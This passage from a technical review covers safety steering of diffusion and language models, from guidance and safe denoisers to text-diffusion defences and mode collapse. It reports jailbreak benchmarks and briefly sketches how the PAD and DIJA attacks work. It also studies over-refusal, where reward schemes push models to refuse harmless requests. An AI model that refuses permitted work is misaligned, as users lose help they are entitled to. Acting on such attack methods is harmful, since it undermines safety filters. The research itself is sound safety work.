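| 10 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.002 |

Both samplers are correct without extra guidance. With it, neither samples from the target distribution, and their outputs also differ from each other, so the same γ can produce very different distributions. Bradley and Nakkiran also prove that, in the limit of small steps, the stochastic sampler alternates between a denoising step for the conditional distribution and a single step of Langevin dynamics towards a sharpened distribution with exponent 2γ − 1. A single Langevin step is not enough for the samples to converge to the sharpened distribution.

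### What strong guidance does to mixtures

*What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) studies the yes-or-no case for images. If two classes of images do not overlap, the tempered target is the same for every γ. But the paper proves that when the classes occupy separate intervals on a line, strong guidance sends almost all samples close to the end of the chosen interval farthest from the other class.

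This happens because noise blurs the boundary between the classes. All finished images in the class get the same score, but a noisy image far from the other class is more likely to belong than one near it, so the guidance term pushes samples away from the other class. At γ = 1, this push exactly cancels the prior score's pull towards that class. At higher γ, the push is stronger than the pull.

Chidambaram and colleagues also explain why strong guidance distorts images. A sample moving toward the edge first overshoots it, entering a region where training data are scarce and the learned score is unreliable. For any nonzero average score error, they construct cases in which a large enough γ leaves nearly all samples outside the range of the data.

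Later work qualifies these results. *Angle Domain Guidance* (2025) shows that with many classes in many dimensions, samples gather at the edge only for "surface classes", which include both classes in the one-dimensional, two-class case. *Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) finds that guidance of any strength reproduces the right distribution in the limit of infinitely many dimensions. When the number of dimensions d is finite, the mean overshoots by a relative amount of order 1/√d, and the variance shrinks.

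*Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for the guided distribution when the conditional model has several modes and the unconditional model is a single Gaussian around their centre. Guidance multiplies each mode's offset from the centre by γ, then makes outputs more likely near the one the sampler produces from zero initial noise. Both effects also appeared in large pretrained image generators, though the second only to a limited degree.

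In their one-dimensional example, the conditional modes are at −3 and +3 with variance 1, and the unconditional Gaussian is centred at zero. At γ = 3, the formula puts half of the positive samples beyond 8.1, where the conditional model produces almost none. This shift comes mainly from the tempered target, whose modes are near −9 and +9, rather than from rescaling. The ratio p(x | y)/p(x), which serves as the likelihood, grows without limit away from the centre, although a real probability cannot exceed 1. A poor unconditional model can therefore distort the target even without sampling error.

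A classifier may not notice such changes. *Classifier-Free Guidance in Flow Matching* tested a mixture of eight components arranged in a circle.

In this 2026 experiment, every sample at γ = 3 was still in the chosen component, but the variance within that component fell to about a quarter of its value under ordinary conditional sampling.

Masked diffusion, the closest of these cases to text, behaves similarly. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) finds that the sampled distribution differs from the tempered one at every guidance strength above that of ordinary conditional sampling, slightly at first and severely at high strengths.

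### Step sizes, oscillation and early stopping

DPS users rarely set γ directly. Most use the ζ-DPS rule, which divides the guidance by the current mismatch, with a tuned constant α between 0.2 and 1. Porteous and colleagues worked out the target this implies for a standard noise schedule:

p(x) · exp(−18,000 α ‖A(x) − y‖)

The mismatch is no longer squared, and the target no longer depends on the measurement's noise level. At α = 1, a mismatch of 0.001 divides an image's weight by about 66 million, however noisy the scanner was. The rule turns a soft likelihood into something close to a hard constraint.

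It also makes the sampler unstable, because guidance steps keep the same length however small the mismatch is. If a sample is 0.1 below the required value and the step is 0.35, it lands 0.25 above, and the next step returns it to 0.1 below. Finer time steps do not help, since the rule cancels the step size. In a two-dimensional test with α = 0.35, Porteous and colleagues found 10,000 samples spread over a band reaching 0.35 to either side of the constraint, wider than the prior's standard deviation of 0.22.

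They fixed this with an implicit update, which evaluates the guidance at the point where the step ends instead of where it begins. A sample within reach of the constraint then stops on it, as every sample did in the same test. This update stops the oscillation but does not restore the measurement's noise level. When they steered a generator of handwritten digits towards the digit 3, the ordinary sampler also oscillated, yet the classifier remained very confident of the right digit, so a high score does not show that the sampler has settled.

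Practitioners more often avoid the oscillation by switching guidance off early and letting the unsteered model finish. Porteous and colleagues prove that this reweights the prior differently. Each clean image gets the average weight of its noisy versions at the moment guidance stops, so an unsafe image gains weight if its noisy versions resemble those of safe images.

Suppose that in the toy world +1 is safe, −1 is unsafe, and guidance is exact until it stops. The posterior contains only +1, but 22% of samples still end at −1 if guidance stops at σ_t = 1, and about 3% do if it stops at σ_t = 0.5. Stopping early is therefore riskiest for harms that depend on small details, because the model determines those last.

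Stopping early can also offset the overshoot from a large γ, and *Classifier-Free Guidance* recommends it for that reason. The two distortions may roughly cancel for one prompt but not another, so a schedule that works well on average may still work poorly for a particular prompt.

### The case for strong guidance

Many users want a good picture and don't care whether the posterior is faithful. Geyfman and colleagues concede that the bias may not matter for natural images, where people prefer close adherence over calibration. Bradley and Nakkiran point out that without extra guidance, even large text-to-image models tend to produce incoherent pictures that do not match the prompt.

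There are two possible explanations for why guidance helps. It may sharpen the distribution in a way people like, for example by favouring clear pictures of a single subject over the clutter typical of web images. It may also steer samples away from regions where the learned scores are inaccurate. If the second explanation is right, a guided model can be closer to the true distribution than an unguided one, and theorems that assume perfect scores do not account for part of the benefit.

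Wanting higher scores is still a better reason for tempering than for rescaling. Metzer, Elad and colleagues (2026), in *Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling*, prove that at each noise level, the tempered distribution achieves the highest average log-probability of the label for a given KL divergence from the conditional distribution. Each further small gain in that average increases the divergence by γ − 1 times the gain, which is twice the gain at γ = 3 and seven times the gain at γ = 8. In their tests on widely used image models, standard classifier-free guidance fell short of this optimum, and some alternative methods did better.

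Safety teams have their own reason to set γ above 1. If p(safe | x) is the share of users for whom a response is safe, exact tempering with γ = 3 lowers the rate of unsafe responses in the cleaner example from 12.9% to 8.0%, but produces a few more refusals.

Raising γ can still help when later steering is unreliable. If steering stops after the first token, using the larger γ to choose A 96% of the time leaves 12% of outputs unsafe, compared with 25% under the exact rule. If exact steering continued to the end, both rates would be zero, and the larger γ would only suppress safe answers that begin with B.

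Under strong guidance, how often an outcome appears among the samples no longer indicates its probability. If 5% of guided samples show a tumour, that figure depends on γ and the sampler, so a doctor cannot read it as a 5% chance. For the same reason, a safety team cannot reliably use steered outputs to estimate how often a rare kind of answer should occur.

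## Steering away from a set of unsafe examples

A safety team may lack a reliable classifier but have a collection of images or texts that its model should never imitate. Safe denoisers use such a collection to steer a diffusion model without retraining it. They start from an exact formula for hard conditioning, so their errors come from estimating the formula's terms.

### The safe-denoiser identity

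Suppose every finished image is either safe or unsafe, and let π be the probability that the clean image behind a noisy image x_t is unsafe. The model's prediction is an average over the possible clean images, and grouping them by label gives

model prediction = (1 − π) · safe prediction + π · unsafe prediction

where the safe prediction averages only the safe images and the unsafe prediction only the unsafe ones. Solving for the safe prediction gives an identity that Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) proved in *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models*:

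safe prediction = model prediction + β* · (model prediction − unsafe prediction)

β* = π / (1 − π)

The weight β* is the odds that x_t came from unsafe data. It is 0.25 at π = 0.2, 1 at π = 0.5, and 99 at π = 0.99, and grows without limit as π approaches 1. Tweedie's formula turns the safe prediction into the score of the hard posterior. A sampler that used the exact terms would therefore not need a point estimate or a guidance strength.

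In the toy world, let +1 be safe and −1 unsafe, with σ_t = 1. At x_t = 0.5, π is 27%, β* is 0.37 and the model predicts 0.46. The safe prediction is 0.46 + 0.37 × 1.46 = 1, the only safe image. At x_t = −2, π is 98%, β* is 55 and the model predicts −0.964, only 0.036 from the unsafe prediction of −1. Adding 55 times this gap to the model's prediction again gives +1, but an error of 0.01 in the unsafe prediction would shift the result by 0.55. The identity is most sensitive to errors when the sample is almost certainly heading for an unsafe image.

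The size of the weight matters too. In a two-dimensional test, Kim and colleagues found that with the correct weight, samples covered the whole safe area and avoided the unsafe region. Halving the weight left samples in the unsafe region, and doubling it also emptied the safe area around that region.

### What developers approximate

The pretrained network supplies the model prediction. For the unsafe prediction, Kim and colleagues take a weighted average of N unsafe examples, giving more weight to those that could more plausibly have produced x_t when noise was added. For nudity, they used 515 images that a detector scored above 0.6.

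If the examples were a random sample of the model's own unsafe outputs, their average would approach the unsafe prediction as N grew, so using a finite set does not in itself invalidate the identity. But a collection from elsewhere has gaps, and it gives the sampler no information about the kinds of unsafe image it lacks.

Replacing β* breaks the identity. The exact odds compare the density of unsafe data around x_t with the density of safe data, and computing the safe density would require a pass over billions of training images at every step. So Kim and colleagues keep only the unsafe density and multiply it by a tuned constant η.

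In the toy world, if we tune η to give the correct weight at x_t = −1, the weight at x_t = 0.5 is 2.4 instead of 0.37, and the "safe prediction" is 4.0, far beyond any clean image. At x_t = −2, the weight is 4.5 instead of 55, and the prediction stays at −0.80. The density falls on both sides of the unsafe example, but the true odds keep rising as the sample moves away from the safe example.

The true odds also depend on the prompt, because the prior does. Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator, produces nudity for 96% of one set of adversarial prompts. For a prompt with that rate, β* should be about 25 from the first step, and for a prompt about teapots it should be close to zero. The density estimate ignores the prompt, so it gives both prompts the same weight at the same noisy image.

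The last approximation is that Kim and colleagues apply the correction only early in sampling, because a blend of unsafe images acts as structured noise once the model is adding fine detail. As with other guidance that stops early, the identity no longer holds for samples that have not settled on a safe image when the correction stops. For a mostly safe prompt, the exact weight would start near zero and rise only in samples that drift towards unsafe images.

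### Repulsion and its timing

Kim, Kim and Park (2026), in *Safety-Guided Flow*, reach a similar correction by treating the unsafe examples as sources of a repulsive force. They measure the distance between the current sample and the set with the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard distance between distributions, and push the sample in the direction that increases it:

push ∝ Z(x) · (x − weighted average of the examples)

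Z(x) is the average closeness of x to the examples, with nearby examples weighted more heavily. Kim, Kim and Park prove that the implemented safe denoiser makes the same correction up to a positive factor. The identity requires that factor to match the odds β*, but in the implementation it is a free setting. The correction therefore has the posterior's direction but may have the wrong size.

They also offer a proof that early guidance is more effective. It uses a barrier function h that is positive for safe states and negative for unsafe ones. They assume that, near the boundary, the repulsion points towards the safe side and the unguided model's movement across the boundary shrinks to zero at the boundary. Under these assumptions, enough repulsion before some deadline moves the sample clear of the unsafe region, and earlier repulsion has more effect. Guidance can stop after the deadline,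 provided the unguided model never moves a safe state back into the unsafe region.

They acknowledge that the assumption about the unguided model is strong. Taken literally, it means that unguided samples never cross the boundary, so the starting noise would already be on the same side as the finished image. That is implausible for a boundary that separates kinds of images.

The experiments support early guidance more directly. Attacks succeeded least often when guidance covered the first 20% or 40% of sampling, even when Kim, Kim and Park held the total amount of guidance constant. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) also focuses on when to intervene, and treats training-free guidance as an explicit control process that depends on the current state.

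Kim, Kim and Park also compared the two repulsion methods as additions to SAFREE, which edits the numerical representation of the prompt to remove unsafe concepts. The table below shows the share of images that a nudity detector flagged for three sets of adversarial prompts. The last column shows the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares images generated from ordinary prompts with real images. A lower FID means a closer match.

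| Method | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 79.7% | 80.9% | 96.2% | 25.0 |
| SAFREE | 27.8% | 35.3% | 60.1% | 25.3 |
| SAFREE + safe denoiser | 12.7% | 20.7% | 46.9% | 22.6 |
| SAFREE + Safety-Guided Flow | 5.1% | 16.4% | 42.3% | 23.7 |

Steering adds at most about 0.1 seconds to the 4.2 seconds each image takes. The gains are large, but under hard conditioning the first three columns would be zero, except where the detector disagrees with the definition of unsafe. On the MMA-Diffusion prompts, whose wording gives little sign of their purpose, more than two in five images remain unsafe with either combination.

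Examples can also describe things the prompt doesn't name. When prompted for Barbie as the face of the world's most famous paintings, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced an imitation of Munch's *The Scream*. Kim and colleagues' method removed the style and kept Barbie when given four versions of the painting as examples to avoid.

### From images to text

*The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (Yusuf, Jiang and Park, 2026) applies the identity to masked diffusion. The prediction at each masked position is a list of token probabilities, and the formula holds for it unchanged. In the earlier example, tokens A and B each have a prior probability of 0.5, and their values are 0.9 and 0.3. This gives a π of 0.4 and a β* of 0.67, and unsafe texts contain A 12.5% of the time. The safe probability of A is then 0.5 + 0.67 × (0.5 − 0.125) = 0.75, the same as under exact conditioning.

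Text needs a different rule for weighting the examples. At a noise level where each token survives with probability α and otherwise becomes a mask, the probability that a reference text turns into the current draft is

α^(matching tokens) · (1 − α)^(masked tokens)

A reference text's weight is zero if any visible token in the draft differs from it. The model writes the draft itself, so within a few steps the draft differs from every reference and all the weights become zero. With a finite set of references, the exact formula therefore blocks only verbatim copies.

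The Safety-Aware Denoiser (SAD) therefore multiplies the score by a small number for each mismatch instead of by zero, and the program averages the log score over the length of the reference. Averaging makes the weights much more even. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and one 100-token reference matches the draft in ten more places than another. Without averaging, the first would get about e^108 times the weight of the second. With averaging, it gets about three times the weight, so the unsafe prediction blends many references that have little to do with the draft. SAD also compares the draft with each reference position by position, so a harmful phrase that appears one word later than in the reference no longer matches.

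SAD then applies the correction to log-probabilities, because the original formula can produce negative probabilities when its terms are estimated. Even with the correct β* and unsafe prediction, this would pick A 79% of the time instead of 75%, a modest error compared with the others. As with images, SAD guides only the early steps, usually the first quarter.

Yusuf, Jiang and Park tested SAD on toxic openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text fragments from the web, and used the classifier Llama Guard 3 to identify unsafe continuations. With SAD, the unsafe rate fell from 38.4% to 32.6% for MDLM, a small text diffusion model, and from 19.8% to 14.8% for the larger LLaDA. The references in these tests came from the same collection as the prompts; references from two other datasets helped less. On harmless prompts, MDLM's continuations were about as similar to human ones with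 SAD as without it.

MDLM's unsafe rate fell from 34.8% with 100 references to 31.2% with 1,000, then rose to 32.8% with 5,000, and LLaDA showed a similar pattern. The rise is unexpected because more references should bring a sampled average closer to its true value. The differences are small enough to be partly noise, but Yusuf, Jiang and Park suggest that extra references dilute the relevant ones.

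They also compared SAD with two other training-free methods on 100 prompts. Best-of-8 generates eight texts and keeps a safe one. FK steering runs several drafts in parallel and copies the promising ones. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, and it is usually low for fluent text.

| Method | Unsafe | Perplexity | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified MDLM | 42% | 49.0 | 15 minutes |
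| Best-of-8 | 38% | 51.3 | 2.0 hours |
| FK steering, 8 drafts | 32% | 42.6 | 8.7 hours |
| SAD | 33% | 34.6 | 18 minutes |

SAD clearly needs the least compute of the three. The best-of-8 result is odd, because if each draw were independently unsafe 42% of the time, all eight would be unsafe only 0.1% of the time. Either the selection used a different standard from the final judge, or many prompts led to unsafe text almost every time. With 100 prompts, the unsafe rates are also uncertain by several percentage points.

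Memorisation suits the method better, because the team can list exactly which texts the model should not reproduce. On a model fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, Yusuf, Jiang and Park hid a random tenth of each training text and counted the texts that an attacker had at least a 50% chance of recovering within 10,000 attempts. SAD reduced the share of such texts from 62.2% to 11.0%. With only 3% of the tokens hidden, the attacker could recover every text with or without SAD.

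### A check against the posterior

Refusals provide a test of how close SAD comes to the hard posterior. On WildJailbreak, a set of prompts that try to elicit harmful answers, the chat version of LLaDA refused 87.4% of the time, and a classifier labeled 4.6% of all responses as successful attacks, so at least 82.8% of responses were refusals that the classifier labeled safe. Conditioning on safety cannot lower this share, because it removes only unsafe responses.

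With SAD, the refusal rate was 6.6%, while the attack success rate fell only from 4.6% to 4.2%. So the total variation distance between SAD's outputs and the hard posterior, averaged over the prompts, is at least 0.76. Some of the missing refusals may have just been reworded, because the detector searches for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", but exact conditioning would have kept those phrases too.

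Yusuf, Jiang and Park describe the change as a shift from refusing to engaging with the topic. Llama Guard sometimes flagged more responses after the shift. They think the style of the responses triggered the extra flags, but they cannot rule out real harm without human raters. Some users may prefer the new answers, but the safety label does not account for the change.

SAD was more useful against PAD than against DIJA, two attacks designed for text diffusion. PAD places fixed phrases such as "Step 1:" in the region that the model fills in, and SAD lowered its success rate on a newer LLaDA model from 43.6% to 29.0%. DIJA surrounds the masked positions with harmful context. SAD can change only the masked positions, and it lowered DIJA's success rate only from 64.3% to 62.8%.

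### The October 2026 follow-up

Yusuf, Shin and colleagues (2026) state in *The Tokens Strike Back* that SAD as implemented offers no theoretical safety guarantee. Their revision, SADDER, applies SAD's correction only at positions where the network's internal activations are closer to the average for harmful responses than to the average for safe ones.

They prove that such a correction is exact at a position if its weight equals the odds that the position is unsafe. SADDER's weight is either zero or a shared estimate, so it does not generally meet this condition. Even correct odds at every position would not guarantee a single safe distribution over whole texts. The prediction given safety at one position matches the prediction given safety at all positions only if the token there is uncorrelated with the safety of the other positions. This holds when every position uses the same yes-or-no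 label for the whole text, but SADDER's selection treats positions differently.

The tests on LLaDA also measured the quality of harmless text. The perplexities in the table are for harmless prompts, with settings and references chosen for each dataset.

| Method | Unsafe, RealToxicityPrompts | Unsafe, BeaverTails | Perplexity | Network evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 38.6% | 38.6% | 17.5 | 32 |
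| SAD | 32.4% | 27.1% | 30.0 / 47.1 | 32 |
| SADDER | 29.4% | 29.9% | 18.4 / 27.8 | 32 |
| Best-of-8 | 19.0% | 18.6% | 19.5 | 256 |

On a harmless prompt, β* is close to zero, so exact steering would leave the text almost unchanged. SAD's perplexity jumps on these prompts, which suggests that its weight is much too large there. This error did not show up in the first paper's similarity scores. SADDER undoes part of the increase in perplexity.

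Best-of-8 is far safer here but takes eight times as much compute. A filter that stops at the first safe text could take less. If every prompt produces unsafe text 38.6% of the time, the filter needs 1.6 draws on average, or about 52 network evaluations. Prompts that rarely lead to safe text would raise that average. The filter also needs a classifier, whereas SAD needs only examples.

A variant of SADDER that begins with eight steps of full SAD reduced another chat model's refusals of safe prompts from 55.5% to 17.9%. Harmful responses to a matching set of unsafe prompts rose from 0% to 6.9%, so the model became more willing to answer in general.

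### Changing the prompt's embedding

*Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Na, Kang and colleagues, 2025) also requires no training, but it adjusts the text embedding, the list of numbers that represents the prompt inside the generator, instead of the image prediction. Changing the embedding changes the prior, so the generator can sample from the posterior for the original prompt only if some choice of embeddings produces that posterior.

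A safety function that guides the embedding also has to get the relative sizes of its scores right, not just their order. In the toy world, scores of 0.9 for +1 and 0.3 for −1 give +1 a posterior probability of 75%. Scores of 0.9 and 0.8 rank the two images in the same order but give +1 only 53%.

### Hard constraints during sampling

Repulsion makes unsafe outputs rarer without excluding them. Robot planners often must exclude them, since a single path through a wall is a failure. They describe the obstacles with a barrier function and correct each sampling step so that the path stays in the safe region.

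*Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti, 2026) proposes a filter of this kind for any pretrained diffusion or flow model. The filter keeps the sample inside a "constricting safety tube", which is loose around the initial noise and tightens gradually during generation, so the filter can work with the generator instead of overriding it at the end.

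This kind of guarantee requires a formula for the constraint that the program can evaluate during sampling, and corrections strong enough to outweigh the model's own updates to the sample. Both are realistic when a robot must avoid a wall, but no one has such a formula for nudity or dangerous advice. If a learned classifier replaces the formula, the guarantee is only that the classifier will label the output safe.

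Satisfying the constraint also doesn't guarantee samples from the hard posterior. Suppose the prior is a standard normal distribution and only nonnegative numbers are safe, so the posterior is the right half of the bell curve, rescaled to integrate to one. A crude shield that moves each negative number to the nearest safe point, zero, always satisfies the constraint. But half its outputs are exactly zero, and its total variation distance from the posterior is 0.5. A gentler shield may come closer to the posterior, but the constraint doesn't require it to produce safe outputs in the right proportions.

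### What the experiments measure

Nearly all experiments on safe denoising measure how often a classifier flags the outputs and how good they look or read. Two comparisons come closer to measuring distance from the safe posterior.

In one test, Kim and colleagues tried to remove female faces from a face generator's output. The share of female faces fell from 64.0% to 55.6%, whereas exact conditioning would have reduced it to zero. The FID between the generated faces and the male faces in the data improved from 109 to 97. A rival repulsion method looks better by removal rate alone, since it lowered the female share to 53.1%, but it worsened the FID to 131.

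The other is a two-dimensional example in which Kim, Kim and Park measured the squared Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. The distance to the target distribution, which excludes the unsafe regions, was 1.009 with guidance throughout and 0.937 with early stopping. Early stopping therefore came closer, but these values alone do not show whether either schedule comes close to the target.

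For large models, researchers could feasibly check whether a steered generator produces the same mixture of safe images as exact sampling from the hard posterior that the nudity detector defines. They can get exact samples by filtering the unmodified model's images with the detector. At the 79.7% unsafe rate of the Ring-A-Bell prompts, this takes about five draws per accepted image, and more for prompts with higher unsafe rates.

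## Why steered output loses diversity

Filtered samples from the unsteered model can also help explain why a steered model's outputs are less varied. Researchers call this loss of variety "mode collapse" whatever its cause, but it has three causes that need different remedies. The target distribution may be concentrated on a few outputs, so that even a perfect sampler would produce little variety. The target may be varied, but the network cannot represent all of it. Or the network could represent the target, but training settles on a few outputs before reaching it.

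A developer can distinguish these causes with two experiments. The first is to draw exact samples from the target by filtering the unsteered model's outputs, and the second is to train a copy of the unsteered network on those samples.

| Cause | Exact samples | Network trained on exact samples |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated target | Little variety | Little variety |
| Limited network | Varied | Modes missing or blurred together |
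| Collapse during training | Varied | Varied |

If acceptable outputs are too rare for filtering, repeating the training with different random seeds can partially check whether it reached the target distribution. The KL-regularised objective has a single optimum, so runs that end with different output distributions cannot all have reached it. When filtering is practical, comparing steered outputs with the exact samples it produces also reveals errors made during generation, such as when point-estimate guidance gives modes the wrong weights or sequential Monte Carlo loses distinct partial outputs.

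Entropy, a common measure of how spread out a distribution is, can fail to detect a loss of diversity. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) studies image generators whose measured entropy depends only on the noise added at each step, so it stays constant while the images become less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that some language models have the opposite problem, producing outputs more varied than the distribution they should match, depending on the model and dataset.

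### Concentrated targets

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that common training settings specify a concentrated target, whichever algorithm then optimises it. Their argument rests on the odds between two outputs a and b under the tilted distribution:

log( p_β(a) / p_β(b) ) = log( p(a) / p(b) ) + ( r(a) − r(b) ) / β

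If the prior gives both outputs the same probability, their relative probability after steering depends only on the reward gap and β. A gap of 0.1 at β = 0.01 makes the higher-reward output e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value, the factor exceeds 10^43. The other output still has a positive probability, but in practice the model would never produce it.

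If the rewards are equal, the last term vanishes and the target keeps the prior's odds at every β. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure too when the prior's odds are very uneven, because they want every high-reward output to be likely. A developer who wants the safety posterior should disagree, since conditioning keeps the prior's odds among equally safe answers.

When the better output is also the rarer one, the value of β determines which is favoured. In one simulation, one mode has a reward of 0.75 and a log prior probability of −4.05, and the other has a reward of 1.0 and a log prior probability of −5.95. The difference in reward balances the β-weighted difference in log probability at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. Consistent with this, the optimised distribution switched modes between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

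In the simplest language-model experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model was asked for a random number, either 1 or 2, and both answers earned the same reward. Across several values of β and several seeds, all but one of the standard runs ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the original model already favoured. The formula doesn't predict this collapse unless the original odds were already extreme, because the target keeps those odds when the rewards are equal. Any run that settled on 2 moved away from the target.

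Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the reward of every output y that scores above a threshold:

new r(y) = r(z) + β ( log p(z) − log p(y) )

Here z is the most probable good output in the current batch. With the new reward, the tilted distribution gives every good output the same weight, p(z) exp(r(z)/β), so rare good outputs become as likely as common ones. In the number task, many runs with MARA produced 1 and 2 about equally often.

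The results on harder tasks are more modest. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a chat model on conversation data and tested it on open-ended questions. They compared MARA with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used RL method that samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces the above-average ones. The mean number of distinct kinds of answer was 4.01 before training, 3.96 with GRPO, and 4.14 or 4.62 with MARA, depending on the type of KL penalty. The standard errors are about 0.25, so only the 4.62 stands out. A second reward model, not used in training, scored MARA's answers higher than GRPO's, but a measure of semantic variety stayed below its original level with every method. In drug discovery, MARA found 4% to 12% more distinct high-scoring molecules than a standard method.

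MARA also replaces the posterior with a different target. In the household cleaner example, suppose the helpful answer and the refusal both pass the threshold, with r = log p(safe | x) and β = 1. MARA then gives each a probability of 42%, whereas the posterior gives the refusal only 13%. Rare outputs that a classifier wrongly passes would receive the same boost.

### Refusal as the safest answer

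A graded safety score can concentrate the target distribution on refusals. In the household cleaner example, the refusal's safety probability is 1.00, only slightly above the helpful answer's 0.95. Raising the safety probabilities to a higher power increases the refusal's share of the target, from about 13% at power 1 to 36% at power 20 and 97% at power 100.

The two leading answers are equally likely at a power of about 31, which corresponds to β = 0.032. Below that β, the model usually refuses a question it could have answered with a 95% chance of being safe. Better sampling would not help, because the target distribution itself puts most of its probability on refusing.

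Some reward schemes give refusals a much larger advantage. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one that gives 2.0 for refusing an ambiguous request and 0.5 for answering it. With β = 0.5, a model that originally refused 10% of such requests would refuse 69% under the tilted target. A revised scheme gives −0.2 for refusing and 0.5 for answering, which would lower the rate to about 3%. AI judges can create the same incentive without anyone intending it. In one example from *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), a judge ranked four responses to a harmless request, and the refusal earned the second-highest reward.

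Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is common after safety training. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) notes that even training models to reason about a user's intent only partly reduces it. In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured over-refusal before and after safety training with GRPO. The table shows harmful responses to WildJailbreak prompts and refusals of harmless prompts from XSTest, a test for over-refusal.

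| Model | Harmful responses | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 43.0% → 34.5% | 0.8% → 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.4% → 30.1% | 0.4% → 2.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 53.2% → 36.5% | 1.2% → 6.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 49.7% → 12.4% | 0.4% → 25.6% |

The models that became much safer on this test also began to refuse more harmless prompts. Chen and colleagues suggest that suppressing harmful behaviour can generalise to harmless requests, which would be a failure to reach the target. The refusals may not come from a concentrated target, because the target for a harmless prompt is almost the same as the prior if the reward depends only on whether a response is safe.

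Stronger steering also increases refusals when developers change a model's internal activations instead of training it on a reward. *Steer2Edit* (2026) reports that as the strength of uniform steering rose from 0 to 1.5, a Llama 2 chat model's average safety score rose from 49.9% to 80.1%, and its refusals of harmless but borderline-looking prompts rose from 60.1% to 76.0%. Editing selected parts of the network instead reached 88.1% safety with 66.4% refusals, so a model can become safer without refusing as many of these prompts as it does under uniform steering. In *Genesis Steering* (2026), the share of harmless prompts that a model refused rose from 16% to 50%, 98% and 100% as the steering dose increased. This is weaker evidence of a side effect, because the steering was meant to change refusal directly.

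The effect in these experiments is in the calculated direction, but the experiments cannot confirm its size. Confirming the size would require a known prior and a graded safety score raised to known powers.

### Limited networks and the two KL divergences

When a network cannot represent the whole target, the divergence it is trained to minimise determines what it leaves out. KL-regularised RL minimises reverse KL, KL(model ‖ target), while ordinary supervised training on samples from the target minimises forward KL, KL(target ‖ model).

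Textbooks call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering". *CoDMD* (2026) proves the mode-seeking claim for a target made of separate components when the model must choose exactly one. The reverse KL of choosing component i is −log π_i, where π_i is that component's weight, so choosing the heaviest component minimizes it. Forward KL is infinite for every choice, because each one assigns zero probability to some outputs the target can produce.

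The usual example fits a single Gaussian to a target with two peaks, say at −3 and +3, each with variance 1. Minimizing forward KL gives a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 10, which puts 25% of its probability between −1 and 1, where the target has only 2%. Minimizing reverse KL fits the Gaussian to one peak when the peaks are far enough apart, as *Variational f-divergence Minimization* (2019) describes. But minimizing reverse KL does not always fit a single peak, even with a limited model. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) shows a two-peak example in which the reverse-KL fit also spreads across both peaks and the valley between them.

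Training with either divergence preserves every mode if the model can match the target and training succeeds, because both divergences are zero only at the target. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, add that the two give nearly the same gradients once the model is close to the target. In distillation, a student network learns to imitate a teacher's next-token probabilities. In their small test model, the student matched the teacher's entropy under either divergence when it had few contexts to learn.

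When the student had more contexts than it could fit, forward KL made the student's outputs more varied than the teacher's. Their average entropy was higher by an amount equal to the remaining KL divergence. Reverse KL made the outputs less varied than the teacher's, but when the task became hard enough, reverse KL also made them more varied. In the experiments with large language models, Zucchet and Linderman saw no average increase in variety under reverse KL. A language model can easily represent two styles of answer to one prompt, but limited capacity may still matter because the model must handle millions of prompts with the same weights.

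Some researchers try to preserve variety by changing the KL penalty. Li et al. (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, penalise a forward-type divergence from the starting model. On mathematics and database queries, this improved both single-attempt accuracy and the chance of success within several attempts.

However, GX-Chen and colleagues show that replacing the penalty with forward KL changes the target itself, to

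β p(x) / (Λ − r(x))

where the constant Λ makes the probabilities sum to one. This target can be concentrated too. With r = log p(safe | x) and β = 0.01, it gives the refusal in the cleaner example 90%, compared with 97% under the usual penalty. The objective is also not a forward KL divergence to any fixed target, so the mass-covering intuition does not carry over.

### Collapse among equally good outcomes

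RL without a KL penalty can concentrate on one outcome even when another earns the same reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* analyses a model that has one adjustable number for each outcome and converts these numbers into probabilities with a softmax. If training follows the exact gradient of the expected reward, the log ratio between outcomes i and j changes at the rate

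p_i a_i − p_j a_j

where the advantage a is an outcome's reward minus the current average. Each outcome's probability multiplies its own update, so the more common outcome pulls ahead.

Suppose the helpful answer and the refusal earn 1, and the other two answers earn 0. The average reward is 0.6, so both good answers have an advantage of 0.4. Each update is the answer's probability times its advantage, which is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 for the helpful answer but only 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 for the refusal. The feedback suppresses refusals here, but on a prompt that the model already refuses most of the time, it would suppress the safe helpful answers.

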